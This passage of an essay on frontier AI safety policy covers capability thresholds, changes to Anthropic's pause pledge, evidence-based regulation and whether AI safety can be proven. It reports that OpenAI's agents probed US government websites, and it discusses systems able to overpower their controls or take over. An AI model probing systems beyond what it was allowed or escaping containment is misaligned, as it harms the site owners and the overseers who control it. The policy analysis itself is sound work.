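METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies and describes what the policies share. One common element is a set of capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and require new protections. If a company waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold, it can carry on as before when its tests are inconclusive. Anthropic instead added stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

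Anthropic has since weakened a more important promise, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a real argument for this, because a pause by one careful company may just hand the lead to a careless one. But it means that a missing safeguard is no longer enough on its own to stop work, as it was under the old pledge.

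Anthropic can still choose to delay training a model. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Amodei denied that a security incident caused the delay. He also writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". On that view, Anthropic continues development until something persuades it that AI cannot be built safely.

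In September 2026, after its agents had probed US government websites, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This puts the burden on the developer while a model is still in training, much earlier than most laws do. But OpenAI decides for itself when it has met the burden, because the condition it set is its own confidence rather than a safety case that outsiders can examine.

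### How much evidence a law should need

Newsom's veto message is part of a wider debate about "evidence-based" AI policy. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, defends the idea and argues that policy should both draw on scientific evidence and help produce it. Governments could encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers who look for faults in models.

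In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable, but warn that regulators will systematically neglect risks that are hard to study if they must meet too high a standard of evidence before they act. They note that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose 15 goals for regulation that would help people find, study and discuss the risks of AI.

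The historical comparison has a weakness, since tobacco and fossil fuels are cases where the danger turned out to be real. Companies facing a false alarm would also have asked for more evidence, and they would have been right. The comparison still shows that a request for evidence can benefit the side that controls the evidence, as Weeramantry argued about France.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both recommend rules that generate evidence, and they differ mainly over what to do while that evidence is missing. For disclosure and testing rules, I think the worry about high standards of evidence is decisive. If a legislature demands strong evidence of danger before it requires anyone to look for danger, the evidence may never appear. These rules also impose a small enough burden that a low probability of serious harm can justify them, but that probability would not be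 enough to justify a ban.

### Whether anyone could prove that a system is safe

Developers may object that nobody can prove a system will never seek power, so requiring such proof amounts to a ban. Navaie (2026) accepts much of the premise in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. He calls alignment research an attempt to "prove the negative" and grants that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because the situations it might meet are practically unlimited.

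Navaie still wants safety claims to face far stricter scrutiny than ordinary claims about performance. He points to clinical trials, which can't cover every kind of patient but make claims about medicines much more reliable. An AI regulator could likewise ask for a specific claim about a specific use, such as the one about office budgets, and a developer could meet that burden.

This reply is weaker where the possible harm is a catastrophe. Commercial aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It would take about three billion failure-free hours to support a figure like that by testing alone, but engineers manage with far fewer because they understand how aircraft parts fail. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, since AI researchers have neither long accident records nor a settled list of the ways a model can go wrong.

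If a system is too weak to take over, or people can reliably contain it, a developer can make its case without knowing the system's goals, so the objection fails. But the objection holds for a system that could overpower its controls, because the developer would have to show that the system is trustworthy, and nobody currently knows how to do that to a high standard. A rule requiring such proof would in practice prohibit the system until the science improved, and its supporters should defend it as a prohibition.

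Developers and researchers could improve on present practice well before anyone settles that argument. In a small pilot study, Navaie looked for independent checks in ten papers on alignment and safety and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers and only one rater, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Even so, a regulator who received a safety case today would probably find that much of the research behind it had been checked only by the people who did it.
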